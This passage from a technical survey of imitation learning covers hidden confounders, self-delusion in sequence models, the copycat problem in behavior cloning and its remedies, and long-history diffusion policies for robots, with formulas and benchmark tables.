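Cloning from the history doesn't achieve this. It gives π_h(h_t) + E[u_t | h_t], and the second term is not zero because recent states and actions carry information about the noise. DML-IL therefore assumes that the noise at any moment is independent of the noise k steps earlier. The older history h_(t−k) then has no information about u_t, which gives the restriction

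E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0

The algorithm has two stages:

1. Train a model that takes h_(t−k) and generates possible continuations of the run up to time t.
2. Train a policy whose average action over these continuations matches the expert's average action after h_(t−k).

The averaging has to come before the comparison, but the published pseudocode compares a single generated action with the policy's action in the same continuation. Following it literally would result in ordinary cloning, because an accurate model of the continuations also reproduces the link between the noise and the history.

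If rewards are at most 1 per step and J is the expected total reward, the bound on the *imitation gap* is

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ T²(cνε + 2δ)

As before, ε is the error in meeting the restriction and c depends on the noise. The weakness of the instrument is now ν, which increases with k. The new term, δ, measures how much the history leaves unknown about what the expert saw. Extra demonstrations don't reduce δ.

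The bound is weaker than it looks, because ν is infinite if any policy in the learner's class meets the restriction but differs from the expert. In the wind example with s_(t−2) as the instrument, one such policy ignores the current position and steers by −0.16 s_(t−2), which meets the restriction exactly. ResiduIL avoids this problem because its policy takes only the current state as input. DML-IL's policy also takes the older history, so training needs something besides the restriction to guide it to the intended policy.

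Training did find good policies in the experiments. Shao and colleagues used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each and scored policies on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is the expert without noise. One task was a toy model of airline pricing, in which unpredictable operating costs disturb the price and the expert knows the seasonal demand. On this task, cloning did little better than random behavior, whether or not it used the history. ResiduIL did better, and DML-IL did best. The methods ranked in the same order on three simulated robots that had to match a changing target speed known only to the expert.

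The user must choose k and generally can't verify the choice from data. Shao and colleagues tested what happens when the noise lasts 10 steps but the user assumes it lasts fewer.

| Assumed k | Half Cheetah robot | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A modest underestimate of k did little harm on the robot, but the score halved when the assumed k dropped from 6 to 5. Overestimating k keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL's score in ticket pricing fell close to ResiduIL's, because history that old carries little information about the current season. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the action, which is plausible for wind and for costs in dollars. Shao and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails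 in medicine, where hidden causes tend to act in more complicated ways.

### Using noisy measurements as proxies

Sometimes the recordings include an imperfect measurement of the hidden cause. A driver may know how slippery the road is, while the learner has only a sensor that detects wheel slip. Giving the clone the sensor reading helps as long as the sensor stays the same, but another car may have a different sensor, which the clone will misread. Leaving the reading out doesn't solve the problem, because speed also carries information about the road, and that relationship can change too.

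Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, propose a different target for the learner. In each observed state s, the policy should take the action the expert would take most often if someone set the state to s and left the hidden cause to vary as it does in the whole population. Their method, CausIL, estimates that action using the noisy measurement and the previous state as *proxies*, which are observed variables that carry information about the hidden cause.

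Suppose the road is icy 60 percent of the time, and at high speed the expert brakes exactly when it is icy. Drivers avoid high speeds on ice, so only 30 percent of the high-speed moments in the recordings are icy. A clone given only the speed learns not to brake. The sensor gives a warning on 90 percent of icy roads and 20 percent of dry ones, but the learner is not given these two rates.

| Moments | Icy (hidden) | Sensor warns | Expert brakes |
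|---|---|---|---|
| High speed, previously high | 20% | 34% | 20% |
| High speed, previously low | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| All speeds | 60% | 62% | not needed |

The learner finds a mixture of the top two rows that matches the overall warning rate of 62 percent, which is 20 percent of the first row and 80 percent of the second. Since the warning depends only on the ice, this mixture must also match the overall share of ice. Its braking rate is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 60 percent, so the learner should brake at high speed. The learner has worked out how the expert would respond to an intervention on speed without observing the ice.

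In matrix form, with W for the measurement, Z for the previous state and A for the action, the calculation is

P(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W)

The method uses the inverse to find the mixture, so the inverse must exist. If the sensor warned equally often in the top two rows, no mixture would reach 62 percent. More generally, each proxy must have at least as many distinct values as the hidden cause. The measurement must also be unrelated to the observed states once the hidden cause is known, and the previous state must not influence the action directly. For continuous variables, the method solves another conditional moment restriction.

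The finished policy doesn't use the sensor, so replacing the sensor can't affect it. But it also can't brake only on ice. At high speed, it would disagree with the expert in 70 percent of recorded moments, compared with 30 percent for the clone. The target makes sense if the link between speed and ice may change while ice stays about equally common. If ice became much rarer, the target would change.

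Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on intensive-care records with real vital signs. They treated blood lactate as the hidden cause and gave the learner a noisy measurement of it. A clone that used this measurement did much worse when the noise changed, and cloning also suffered when the mix of patients changed. CausIL's error was lower and more stable. However, the records didn't include the doctors' treatments, so they generated them with a formula. The test therefore supports the statistical method but provides little evidence about how real doctors decide.

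### When a policy treats its own actions as evidence

A learner that can act in the environment can also learn about a hidden cause from how the environment responds. But it can mistake its own past actions for evidence about that cause. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A *sequence model*, which predicts each step from the steps before it, learns from recordings of the expert that whichever box someone opens contains the prize.

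In the recordings, the expert's choice of box always revealed where the prize was, so the model learns to predict a prize with certainty once a box is chosen. That prediction is correct for the expert. But when the model acts, it has no information about the boxes and opens one at random, so it should predict a prize with a probability of 50 percent. It still predicts one with certainty, an error Ortega and colleagues call a *self-delusion*.

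The error does more damage when the model has to act repeatedly. In their second example, a player chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Let θ be the hidden context, here the identity of the best machine. A model that simply predicts the expert's next action implicitly estimates θ from everything in the history:

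P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(outcome | action, θ) × P(action | θ)

The last factor describes how the expert's choice depends on θ. It belongs in the formula when the expert acted, but the model's own choices don't depend on θ. Treating them as interventions removes that factor:

P(θ | outcomes, do(actions)) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(outcome | action, θ)

The table shows the probability that a machine is the best one after the model has played it once. Before the first play, this probability is 20 percent.

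| How the model treats its action | Before seeing the outcome | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 60% | 33% | 82% |
| As an intervention | 20% | 8% | 43% |

If the model counts its action as evidence, even a loss raises the probability that the machine it played is the best one above 20 percent. Playing a machine multiplies its odds against any other by six, and a loss only divides them by three. The model can therefore settle on a bad machine and keep playing it while it loses. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, the model played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs where it counted actions as evidence, but ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs where it treated them as interventions.

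The size of the problem depends on whether information about the context comes mainly from the outcomes or from the expert's choices. If the outcomes quickly reveal the context, the two formulas soon agree. They differ greatly when the expert's choices are very informative and the outcomes are noisy.

### Labels from an expert who knows the context

To learn the intervention formula, Ortega and colleagues let the model make its own choices during training and get a label for each step from an expert who knows the context. The model's choices carry no information about the best machine, so it has to rely on the outcomes to predict the labels well. The procedure is very similar to DAgger, but it is meant to remove the bias caused by the hidden context rather than to cover unfamiliar states.

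These labels help only if the learner's observations reveal the context and its policy can remember them. For a policy with no memory of past outcomes, the labels are spread evenly over the five machines, so it plays at random and wins 35 percent of the time. A policy with memory can approach the expert's 55 percent. With the two boxes, memory doesn't help because there is nothing to observe before the only choice. Half of the labels name each box, so the best prediction is an even split.

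Averaging can be worse than guessing when actions are continuous. Suppose an expert knows which side of an obstacle is safe and the learner doesn't. If half of the labels are "left" and half are "right", a policy trained with squared error will average them and steer straight into the obstacle. The scheduling expert who knew all future calls was a poor teacher for a similar reason.

In many tasks, the hidden context becomes clear gradually. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that training on the learner's own runs suits these tasks better than training only on recordings, because the learner practices recovering from its early mistakes. They show that this holds whether or not the learner can query an expert.

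### Inferring the context without asking

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, replace the expert's new labels with practice in the environment:

1. Run the learner's current policy and record what happens.
2. Train an inference network to summarize each run as an estimate of the context, such that the estimate helps predict how the environment responds to actions.
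3. Use this network to estimate the context of every stored demonstration.
4. Clone the expert with the estimated context as an extra input, and repeat.

The practice runs are essential because the learner chose its actions in them without knowing the context, so the network can learn about the context only from the environment's responses. It processes the demonstrations in the same way, which makes its estimate of the context follow the intervention formula. When the finished policy acts, it updates this estimate after each step.

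Vuorio and colleagues tested the method on the slot machines and three control tasks. In one task, only the expert knew whether a moon lander's left and right engines were swapped. The other two hid a target speed or a goal position and gave the learner a noisy hint. Clones with memory did much worse than clones that knew the context, even with unlimited demonstrations. DAgger solved the problem in all three tasks. The new method matched DAgger in two and came close in the third, without querying the expert.

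GAIL beat the clone only on the moon lander. In theory, methods of this type can handle a hidden context, so its failure to do so elsewhere probably reflects how hard they are to train.

The method assumes that the context stays the same throughout a run, which would not hold for a car that drives from dry road onto ice. Unlike DAgger, it also needs demonstrations that cover the states the learner reaches. It may need many practice runs too, since Vuorio and colleagues did not try to keep their number low.

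Ortega and colleagues called it an open problem whether the context can be inferred from recordings alone, because once the learner's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings are enough if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, and each contains every action infinitely often in every state. The learner could then work out how the environment behaved in each recording and copy the expert from the recordings where the environment behaved as it does now. Real demonstrations fall far short of these conditions because a good expert avoids most bad actions.

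### When the mix of contexts changes

In other cases the learner can see the context when it acts, but the context is missing from the recordings. A company may have deleted personal details for privacy, or added a new sensor after collecting the demonstrations. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study what a learner can still learn from such recordings.

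Suppose a film service has two types of viewer. The expert recommends comedies to type A and dramas to type B, but the recordings list only the films. If 30 percent of viewers are type A, 30 percent of the recorded films are comedies. A learner that serves the same mix of viewers can work out the rule, because recommending comedies only to type A is the only fixed rule that gives 30 percent comedies. If the types were equally common, the opposite rule would fit the recordings just as well.

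Suppose that 70 percent of the learner's own viewers are type A. To match the recorded 30 percent of comedies, the learner has to recommend comedies to type B. Every viewer then gets the wrong film, even though the learner's overall mix of recommendations matches the expert's exactly.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the hidden context doesn't affect how the environment changes from step to step, and the mix of contexts may have shifted since the recordings, then some recordings fit two opposite experts, and the best policy for one can be the worst possible policy for the other. But if the context affects how the environment changes and not the reward, any fixed policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is optimal, provided that every context the learner meets also occurred in the recordings.

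A simulated recommender system with 100 expert sessions confirmed the failure. The learner did as well as possible when the mix of users was unchanged, and got worse as the mix shifted. When the mix was reversed, it learned a disastrous policy while its training measure indicated success. The shifts were deliberately extreme.

A reward signal makes such recordings useful again. Tennenholtz and colleagues train the learner to earn reward while staying close to the expert's data, and they reweight whole recorded runs so that the mix of runs resembles the learner's own. An ideal version of this method converges to an optimal policy even if the size of the shift is unknown. In four simulated tasks where a robot helps a disabled person eat, drink, dress or bathe, learning from both the reward and the recordings worked better than learning from the reward alone.

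## Why do policies copy the previous action, and what stops them?

Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine player took its own past choices as evidence about a hidden context. A policy can also misuse past actions by simply repeating them. Suppose a drive lasts 1,000 steps, the driver either accelerates or brakes at each step, and there are 10 stops. The driver switches to the brake and back for each stop, which makes 20 changes of action. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is then right in 980 steps, or 98 percent. When it drives alone, it can only repeat its own previous action, so it continues its first action for the whole drive, either accelerating without ever stopping or staying at rest with the brake on.

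Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it wherever the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer past actions from its observations.

Actual training data is less extreme than the example but still repetitive. Much of this research uses CARLA100, 100 hours of driving by a program in the CARLA simulator. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the steering and acceleration, each on a scale from −1 to 1, change from one step to the next. The squared change was below 0.001 in 68.8 percent of steps and reached 0.1 in only 9 percent.

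### Past actions show up in the images

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input, but a policy that sees several frames doesn't need to be given it. Two successive camera images show how far the car has moved, which reveals a lot about what the driver was just doing.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy infers the previous action when it isn't given that action. Their policy controlled Hopper, a one-legged robot, and saw only the joint positions at two successive moments. They then trained a small network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the current action. Its mean squared error was 0.00038, compared with 0.005 for a network given only the current action, which showed that the policy had reconstructed the previous action from the joint positions.

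A policy that sees only the latest image can't tell how fast anything is moving, or that a pedestrian has just disappeared behind a parked car. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that, in dense simulated traffic, earlier images helped when the policy needed them to estimate the car's speed but hurt when it also had a speedometer reading. Without the speedometer, the policy completed 9.2 percent of routes with one image and 25.7 percent with seven. With the speedometer, it completed 42.7 percent with one image and 33.0 percent with seven.

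### Cars that never start again

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a special case called the inertia problem. Their policy took a single image and the car's speed as input. In the recordings, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stops at a red light and stays there after the light turns green.

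Codevilla and colleagues tested policies on NoCrash, a benchmark they built in CARLA with three levels of traffic, in which a run fails if the car hits something or runs out of time. All the training data came from one town. In a second town with new weather and no traffic, policies trained on 10 hours of driving timed out in 4 percent of runs, and policies trained on 100 hours timed out in 42 percent. When the weather in the second town was familiar, the additional data reduced timeouts from 12.7 to 7.7 percent. But the share of runs that ended with the car standing still and no throttle applied grew with the amount of data. Spencer and colleagues' advice to collect more demonstrations assumes that the new ones differ from the old, and another 90 hours in one small town adds little variety.

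Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This pushes the image features to include visual cues that go with speed, such as the state of a traffic light, so the policy depends less on the speedometer. The success rate in the new town and weather rose from 66 to 90 percent with no traffic and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but some cars still stopped and never restarted.

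### How to tell that a policy is copying

A low success rate doesn't show whether copying is the cause. To check, Wen and colleagues (2020) record the policy as it acts and train a small network to predict each action from only the previous nine. They then do the same with recordings of the expert. If the policy's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, the policy is probably copying.

The clone was more predictable than the expert on all six simulated robots tested, with a prediction error 8 times lower on Hopper and 38 times lower on Humanoid. Clones tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward on the tasks where this gap was wider. Some clones on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started to move. However, the measure can't show whether predictability causes failure or results from it, because a robot that has fallen over and lies still is also very predictable.

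Chuang and colleagues ran a more direct test, which is close to an intervention on the history. At moments when the car was moving and the policy was accelerating, they replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car seemed to have been standing still while the scene ahead stayed the same. An ordinary behavior-cloned policy then stopped accelerating in 40.9 percent of cases. A few of those decisions might be reasonable, since a moving car ahead now looks parked, but in most of them the policy stops accelerating because the past images show the car standing still.

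### Hiding the past, or part of it

Researchers proposed the main remedies between 2018 and 2023, before large pretrained robot policies. Their networks were small, learned one task each, and usually chose one action at a time, without the action chunking that later became common. None of these remedies requires further input from the expert.

The earliest remedy randomly hides the history during training. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at Waymo on about 60 days of human driving. Its input was a map-like drawing of the scene, including a trail of dots for the car's own recent positions. They warn that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down, in which case it will never stop when it drives itself. So they erased the trail in half of the training examples, leaving only the current position.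 They also removed recordings in which the car stood still for a long time.

All the models the paper compared had this dropout, so it doesn't measure how much the dropout helped. The simplest model, a plain clone apart from the dropout, hit a parked car in about half of the trials that required driving around one. In the later 2020 experiments, dropout did worse than plain cloning on five of the six robots. The policy receives the full history in half of its training and always receives it afterward, so it can still learn to copy the previous action when the history is visible.

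Wen and colleagues' own remedy in 2020 removes information instead of hiding frames. An encoder E turns the history into features e, a decoder F predicts the next action from those features, and an adversary D tries to recover the previous action from them:

min over E, F; max over D: ℓ(F(e), a_t) − α ℓ(D(e, a_t), a_(t−1)) + λ KL(p(e) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the cloning loss. The second rewards the encoder when the adversary's predictions are inaccurate. The third is an *information bottleneck*, which penalizes the encoder for every bit of information that distinguishes the features from pure noise.

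The method depends on also giving the adversary the true next action a_t. The next action is usually the same as the previous one, so an encoder that removed everything about the previous action would remove most of what the policy needs. When the adversary already has a_t, the information the two actions share doesn't improve its predictions, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove that information.

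The table shows how much of the reward gap between plain behavior cloning and the expert each method closed. The robots' policies received positions but not speeds as input.

| Task | Adversary, no queries | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 83% | 50% | 87% |
| Ant | 67% | 57% | 82% |
| Hopper | 53% | 46% | 56% |
| Walker2d | 38% | 6% | 86% |
| Reacher | 19% | 22% | 91% |
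| Humanoid | 2% | 3% | 6% |

On Humanoid, DAgger had 100,000 and 500,000 queries. The adversary helped at least as much as 100 expert queries on four of the six robots, but rarely as much as 1,000. The bottleneck alone did about as well on HalfCheetah and nearly as well on Ant, so not all of the gain came from the adversary. De Haan and colleagues' search over masks, given 100 interactions with the environment, did worse than plain cloning on all four robots where it could be used. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not significantly improve results with images.

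### More weight where the action changes

Wen and colleagues (2021) argue that cloning produces a policy that copies the previous action whenever the share of steps where copying fails is smaller than the error of a good policy. In the 1,000-step drive, copying is wrong in only 2 percent of steps, while the policy with the poor camera from the brake-light example is wrong in 3 percent, so cloning yields the copying policy.

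The remedy is to give the 20 switches more weight. If each counts double, copying is wrong in 40 of 1,020 weighted steps, or 3.9 percent, while the camera policy is still wrong in 3 percent, so cloning now selects the camera policy.

To find the switches automatically, Wen and colleagues first train a small network ψ that predicts the expert's action from past actions alone. Its error on each frame then sets that frame's weight in the cloning loss, where x_t is the history of images:

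Σ w_t (π(x_t) − a_t)², with w_t increasing in (ψ(a_(t−1), a_(t−2), …) − a_t)²

Spencer and colleagues' ALICE also reweights stored frames, but it needs a simulator to find the weights. Computing the weights discussed here required only the recorded actions and took less than 15 minutes.

In dense traffic without a speedometer, the method raised the success rate from 25.7 to 36.8 percent, compared with 28.3 percent for DAgger with 120,000 expert labels. With a speedometer, it raised the rate from 33.0 to 43.4 percent, which only matches the policy that saw a single image. In that case the history no longer hurt performance but didn't improve it either, probably because the speedometer already provided most of the useful information in the history.

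The choice of frames matters, since three other weighting schemes, including one that favored frames with rare actions, did worse than no weighting. Very large weights also hurt performance, because the policy learns too little from ordinary frames and sometimes can't stay in its lane. A recording error looks just like a sudden change of action, so in noisy data the worst labels could get the most weight.

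### Predicting the change

Chuang and colleagues split the network in two. The memory module takes the history and learns to predict the *residual*, the change in action r = a_t − a_(t−1). The second part takes the current image and the memory module's features m, and outputs the action. A block between the two keeps the second part's training from altering the memory module.

The reason for predicting the change comes from information theory. Good features would carry as much information as possible about the next action beyond what the previous action already gives, a quantity written I(m; a_t | a_(t−1)). For anyone who knows the previous action, learning the next action and learning the change amount to the same thing. The quantity therefore equals H(r | a_(t−1)) − H(r | m, a_(t−1)), where H measures uncertainty. Leaving a_(t−1) out of the last term can only increase that uncertainty,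 so

I(m; a_t | a_(t−1)) ≥ H(r | a_(t−1)) − H(r | m)

The first term on the right depends only on the data. Training the memory module to predict r reduces the second term, which raises the lower bound.

The previous action still helps predict what the next change will be, since a driver who is already braking can only change to accelerating, but it can't show when the change will come. Chuang and colleagues concede that their objective isn't guaranteed to remove all information about the previous action.

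In dense traffic, success rose from 34.1 percent with plain cloning to 52.0 percent. In the test with copied images, the policy stopped accelerating in 16.2 percent of cases, compared with 23.0 percent for keyframe weighting and 40.9 percent for plain cloning.

One control experiment does not fit the theory well. Training the memory module to predict the *previous* action should fill the features with exactly the wrong information, but the policy still succeeded in 47.0 percent of runs. With three training runs per version, the 5-point difference between this and the full method could be chance. Much of the improvement may come from giving the current image its own path through the network.

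### Priming with a guess from one frame

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, leave the history intact and offer the network something even easier than copying. A first module g sees only the latest image and guesses the action. The main module f then receives that guess along with the whole history. Each module minimizes its own cloning loss:

- First module: ℓ(g(latest image), a_t)
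- Main module: ℓ(f(history, guess), a_t)

The guess contains no information that isn't already in the history. It helps because neural networks tend to find simple functions of their inputs first, and the guess is already close to the right answer, while inferring the previous action from seven images requires a more complicated function.

A small experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Wen and colleagues trained a network on points from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with x between 0 and 1. The curve 1.5x⁴ + 2x looks much the same over that range. They then tested the network for x between 1 and 2, where it had no data. It followed the first curve when they had given it x⁵ as an extra input, but the second when they had given it x⁴ instead, although every training point came from the first.

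In dense traffic, priming raised success from 34.1 to 49.3 percent and cut timeouts from 36.1 to 12.0 percent. Collisions rose from 30.2 to 39.4 percent, partly because cars that would have stalled now drove and could collide. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the same trade-off and adds stalled runs and collisions together, so a policy can't score better just by accelerating more.

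The first module has to receive only the latest image. When it also received the whole history, the success rate was 37.1 percent, close to that of plain behavioral cloning.

### A penalty on leaked information

*Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) turned the aim of the 2020 adversary into an explicit condition. Once we know the expert's current action, the learner's action should carry no further information about the expert's previous one. A copying policy violates this condition because, when the expert is braking, the policy brakes only if the expert was already braking a step earlier.

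Their method, PALR, adds a penalty to the cloning loss:

Total loss = cloning loss + α × HSCIC(features, a_(t−1) | a_t)

HSCIC is a statistical measure of dependence that is zero only if the features and the previous action are independent given the current action. PALR computes it directly from a batch of samples using a formula, so it needs no adversary. Adversaries are hard to train, and Seo and colleagues found that the 2020 adversarial method had not reduced the leakage on Hopper.

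They compared PALR with four of the earlier remedies in nine settings, eight with simulated robots and one in which a car follows a lane. The last column of the table averages those nine scores, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The NoCrash columns give the percentage of successful runs in the training town without a speedometer. Those results come from Chuang and colleagues and the 2022 priming paper.

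| Method | NoCrash, regular traffic | NoCrash, dense traffic | Average in the 2023 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, latest image only | 37.6 | 13.1 | not tested |
| Cloning with history | 67.1 | 34.1 | 56.9 |
| History dropout | 70.1 | 35.6 | not tested |
| Adversary | 58.0 | 31.2 | 58.6 |
| Keyframe weights | 74.4 | 41.9 | 55.0 |
| Residual prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 | 37.2 |
| Priming | 81.1 | 49.3 | 53.1 |
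| PALR | not tested | not tested | 69.6 |
| DAgger, 150,000 labels | 69.7 | 42.7 | not tested |

Residual prediction performed best in dense traffic but worst in the 2023 comparison, where three of the four earlier remedies scored lower on average than plain cloning. Seo and colleagues attribute its poor results to the fact that it doesn't directly penalize dependence on the previous action. The tasks also differ, since most of theirs use joint positions instead of images, but residual prediction did poorly in their lane-following task too, scoring 25.3 compared with 52.5 for plain cloning. All of the rankings come from groups that were testing their own methods, and each paper found its own method to be the best or close to it, except ChauffeurNet, which didn't measure its dropout separately.

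### What the remedies assume

Three of the remedies match or beat DAgger in dense traffic, but this is a modest result because DAgger added little new data. CARLA100 has ten steps per second, so DAgger's 150,000 labels amount to about four hours of driving on top of 100 hours of demonstrations, and its policy still learned mostly from the repetitive recordings. On the small robot tasks, where 1,000 queries supplied more of what the learner needed, DAgger usually came much closer to the expert than the adversary did. Preventing copying also doesn't make a policy robust in general. In new weather, residual prediction's success rate in dense traffic dropped from 52 to 19 percent.

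All of these methods assume engineers already know that the past action is the nuisance, so the methods don't need the search that de Haan and colleagues needed. They would not help with the warning lamp that always matches the pedestrian. The adversary, keyframe weights, residual prediction and PALR use the recorded sequence of actions, which every set of demonstrations contains. Priming requires someone to choose which part of the input matters most, and Wen and colleagues warn that a poor choice can make the policy worse.

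The methods also differ in how they treat history that the task needs. A robot that has to stir a pot three times must keep track of how many times it has stirred. Keyframe weights and priming leave that information available. The adversary and PALR train the policy to discard information about past actions, which could remove the count along with the shortcut. Residual prediction keeps whatever helps to predict a change in action, which might include the count, but loses much else. When Chuang and colleagues controlled the car with the memory module's features and without the current image, the car failed every run.

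Several of these methods need trial runs, rather than expert time, to choose their settings. Seo and colleagues picked the penalty weight α that gave the highest score in the environment, and they note that finding a good value from recordings alone is an open problem. The leak remains if the weight is too small, but the policy ignores the expert if it is too large. Held-out error can't guide the choice. On Hopper, the 2020 adversary without its bottleneck made held-out error ten times worse but more than doubled the reward.

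## Do long histories still harm modern robot policies?

Most widely used robot policies see only the latest one or two camera frames. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute this restriction to worries about causal confusion. But a robot that has to stir a pot three times can't count its stirs from one or two frames, and much of the evidence behind those worries predates two changes in robot policies.

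One change is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of future actions and carries out some or all of them before observing again. A typical policy predicts 16 actions and carries out 8. Copying the previous action works less well for predicting a chunk than for predicting a single action. If the 20 switches between accelerating and braking in the 1,000-step drive come every 50 steps, a policy that repeats the previous action gets 2 percent of single next actions wrong. It gets 11 percent wrong when predicting 10 actions at a time, and 51 percent wrong when predicting 50. A policy that uses observations of the road also makes more mistakes further ahead, but it can predict some of the switches.

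Many current policies are also *diffusion policies*. During training, the network receives an expert's action chunk a mixed with random noise ε, along with the observations o. It learns to predict the noise by minimizing

‖ε − ε_θ(α_k a + σ_k ε, o, k)‖²

Here k is the noise level, and α_k and σ_k set the proportions of action and noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps. A diffusion policy can steer either left or right around an obstacle, whereas a policy trained with squared error would average the two and steer into it.

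### Predicting past actions on purpose

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether diffusion policies copy past actions. It adapted the earlier test for copycats, which compares how well past actions predict the next one for the policy and for the expert. The adapted test divides the prediction error on the expert's recordings by the error on the policy's rollouts, so a ratio above 1 suggests copying. Regression policies with long histories scored above 1, while diffusion policies scored far below it. The diffusion policies' actions depended roughly 10 to 100 times less on past actions than the expert's did.

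Torne and colleagues concluded that diffusion policies use the past too little, so their remedy does the opposite of the earlier ones, which removed information about past actions. In *past-token prediction*, the policy sees the frames from time t − k to t and has to output the actions from t − k to t + h, including those it has already taken. This also provides a check when the policy acts. The policy generates several candidate sequences, each with its own reconstruction â of the past actions. Since the robot knows which actions a it really took, it picks the candidate with the smallest error on them:

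Σ ‖â_τ − a_τ‖², summed over τ from t − k to t − 1

Using five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5 percent on three difficult tasks. The extra training target made a much larger difference. The table shows success rates averaged over six simulated tasks.

| Policy | Two frames | Long history | Long history with past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 49.5% | 16.5% | 80.7% |
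| Regression | 31.3% | 64.8% | 67.8% |

On four real-robot tasks that need memory, such as transferring exactly two scoops, past-token prediction succeeded in 70 percent of runs on average, compared with 15 percent for policies without history. The method needed no extra expert time.

The regression results don't fit the copycat diagnosis well. The regression policies showed the symptom of copying, but a long history doubled their success. The low ratio for diffusion policies is also hard to interpret, because a robot that keeps fumbling produces erratic actions whatever the cause of the fumbling. With a plain long history, the diffusion policies never completed two of the six tasks.

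### Is the problem a lack of coverage?

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *BPP* that plain history did less damage than this in simulation, and traced part of the difference to chunk length. In one task, a robot enters the password 1112134 on nine buttons that change places in every run. It has to know how many digits it has entered, because the digit after a 1 can be 1, 2 or 3. They trained a classifier to predict this number from the policy's internal features. The classifier's error was 7.2 times higher on the policy's own rollouts than on expert recordings if the policy had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, but only 2.9 times higher if it had learned to predict 50.

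A policy trained to predict 50 actions still did much better even when it carried out only 10 before observing again. The benefit therefore comes largely from training the policy to predict further ahead. Chunk length made little difference to a policy that received the true number of digits as an input.

Mark and colleagues then trained the image encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, to output the number of digits directly. This should have helped if the policy had merely failed to learn the right features. Accuracy rose on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own rollouts it fell from 86 to 18 percent, close to the 14 percent expected from guessing among seven values. The share of digits entered correctly fell from 55.5 to 19.0 percent.

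They conclude that the bottleneck is coverage of histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, and expert demonstrations contain few of those that a learner's mistakes produce. They think changing the loss function can't make up for the missing histories.

But the password experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a shortcut. The encoder may have learned a cue that matches the digit count only while an expert is typing, a shortcut that training would never have penalized because coverage was poor. A second experiment supports the coverage explanation more directly. On a real robot that swaps mugs in a coffee machine, adding demonstrations at first made the plain-history policy worse, but with enough of them it matched the method Mark and colleagues propose. However, overfitting to a small dataset would also disappear with more data.

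Human corrections can supply some of the missing histories. *RoboTTT* (2026) describes a variant of DAgger that gives the policy the whole run as context, including the robot's mistakes, but computes the loss only on the human's corrections. The policy therefore learns how to act after a mistake without learning to imitate the mistake. Two kinds of policy with long memories improved substantially with this method.

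### Keeping only the frames that matter

Mark and colleagues' own method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), shrinks the set of possible histories. A *vision-language model*, which answers questions about images, looks at the robot's wrist camera once a second and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the gripper has just dropped marshmallows into the red bowl. If φ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the keyframes are the moments when the answer changes to yes:

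K = {t : φ(o_t) = 1 and φ(o_(t−1)) = 0}

The policy sees only the current frame and these keyframes. As a result, a run in which the robot missed a scoop and tried again looks much like one in which it succeeded the first time. Each answer takes three to five seconds to arrive, so the policy is trained without keyframes less than three seconds old.

| Real-robot task | Current frame | Plain history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
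|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for keys | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

The puzzle figures are the average share of the task completed. Each drawer and puzzle figure comes from 18 runs, so the 4-point gap on the puzzle means little.

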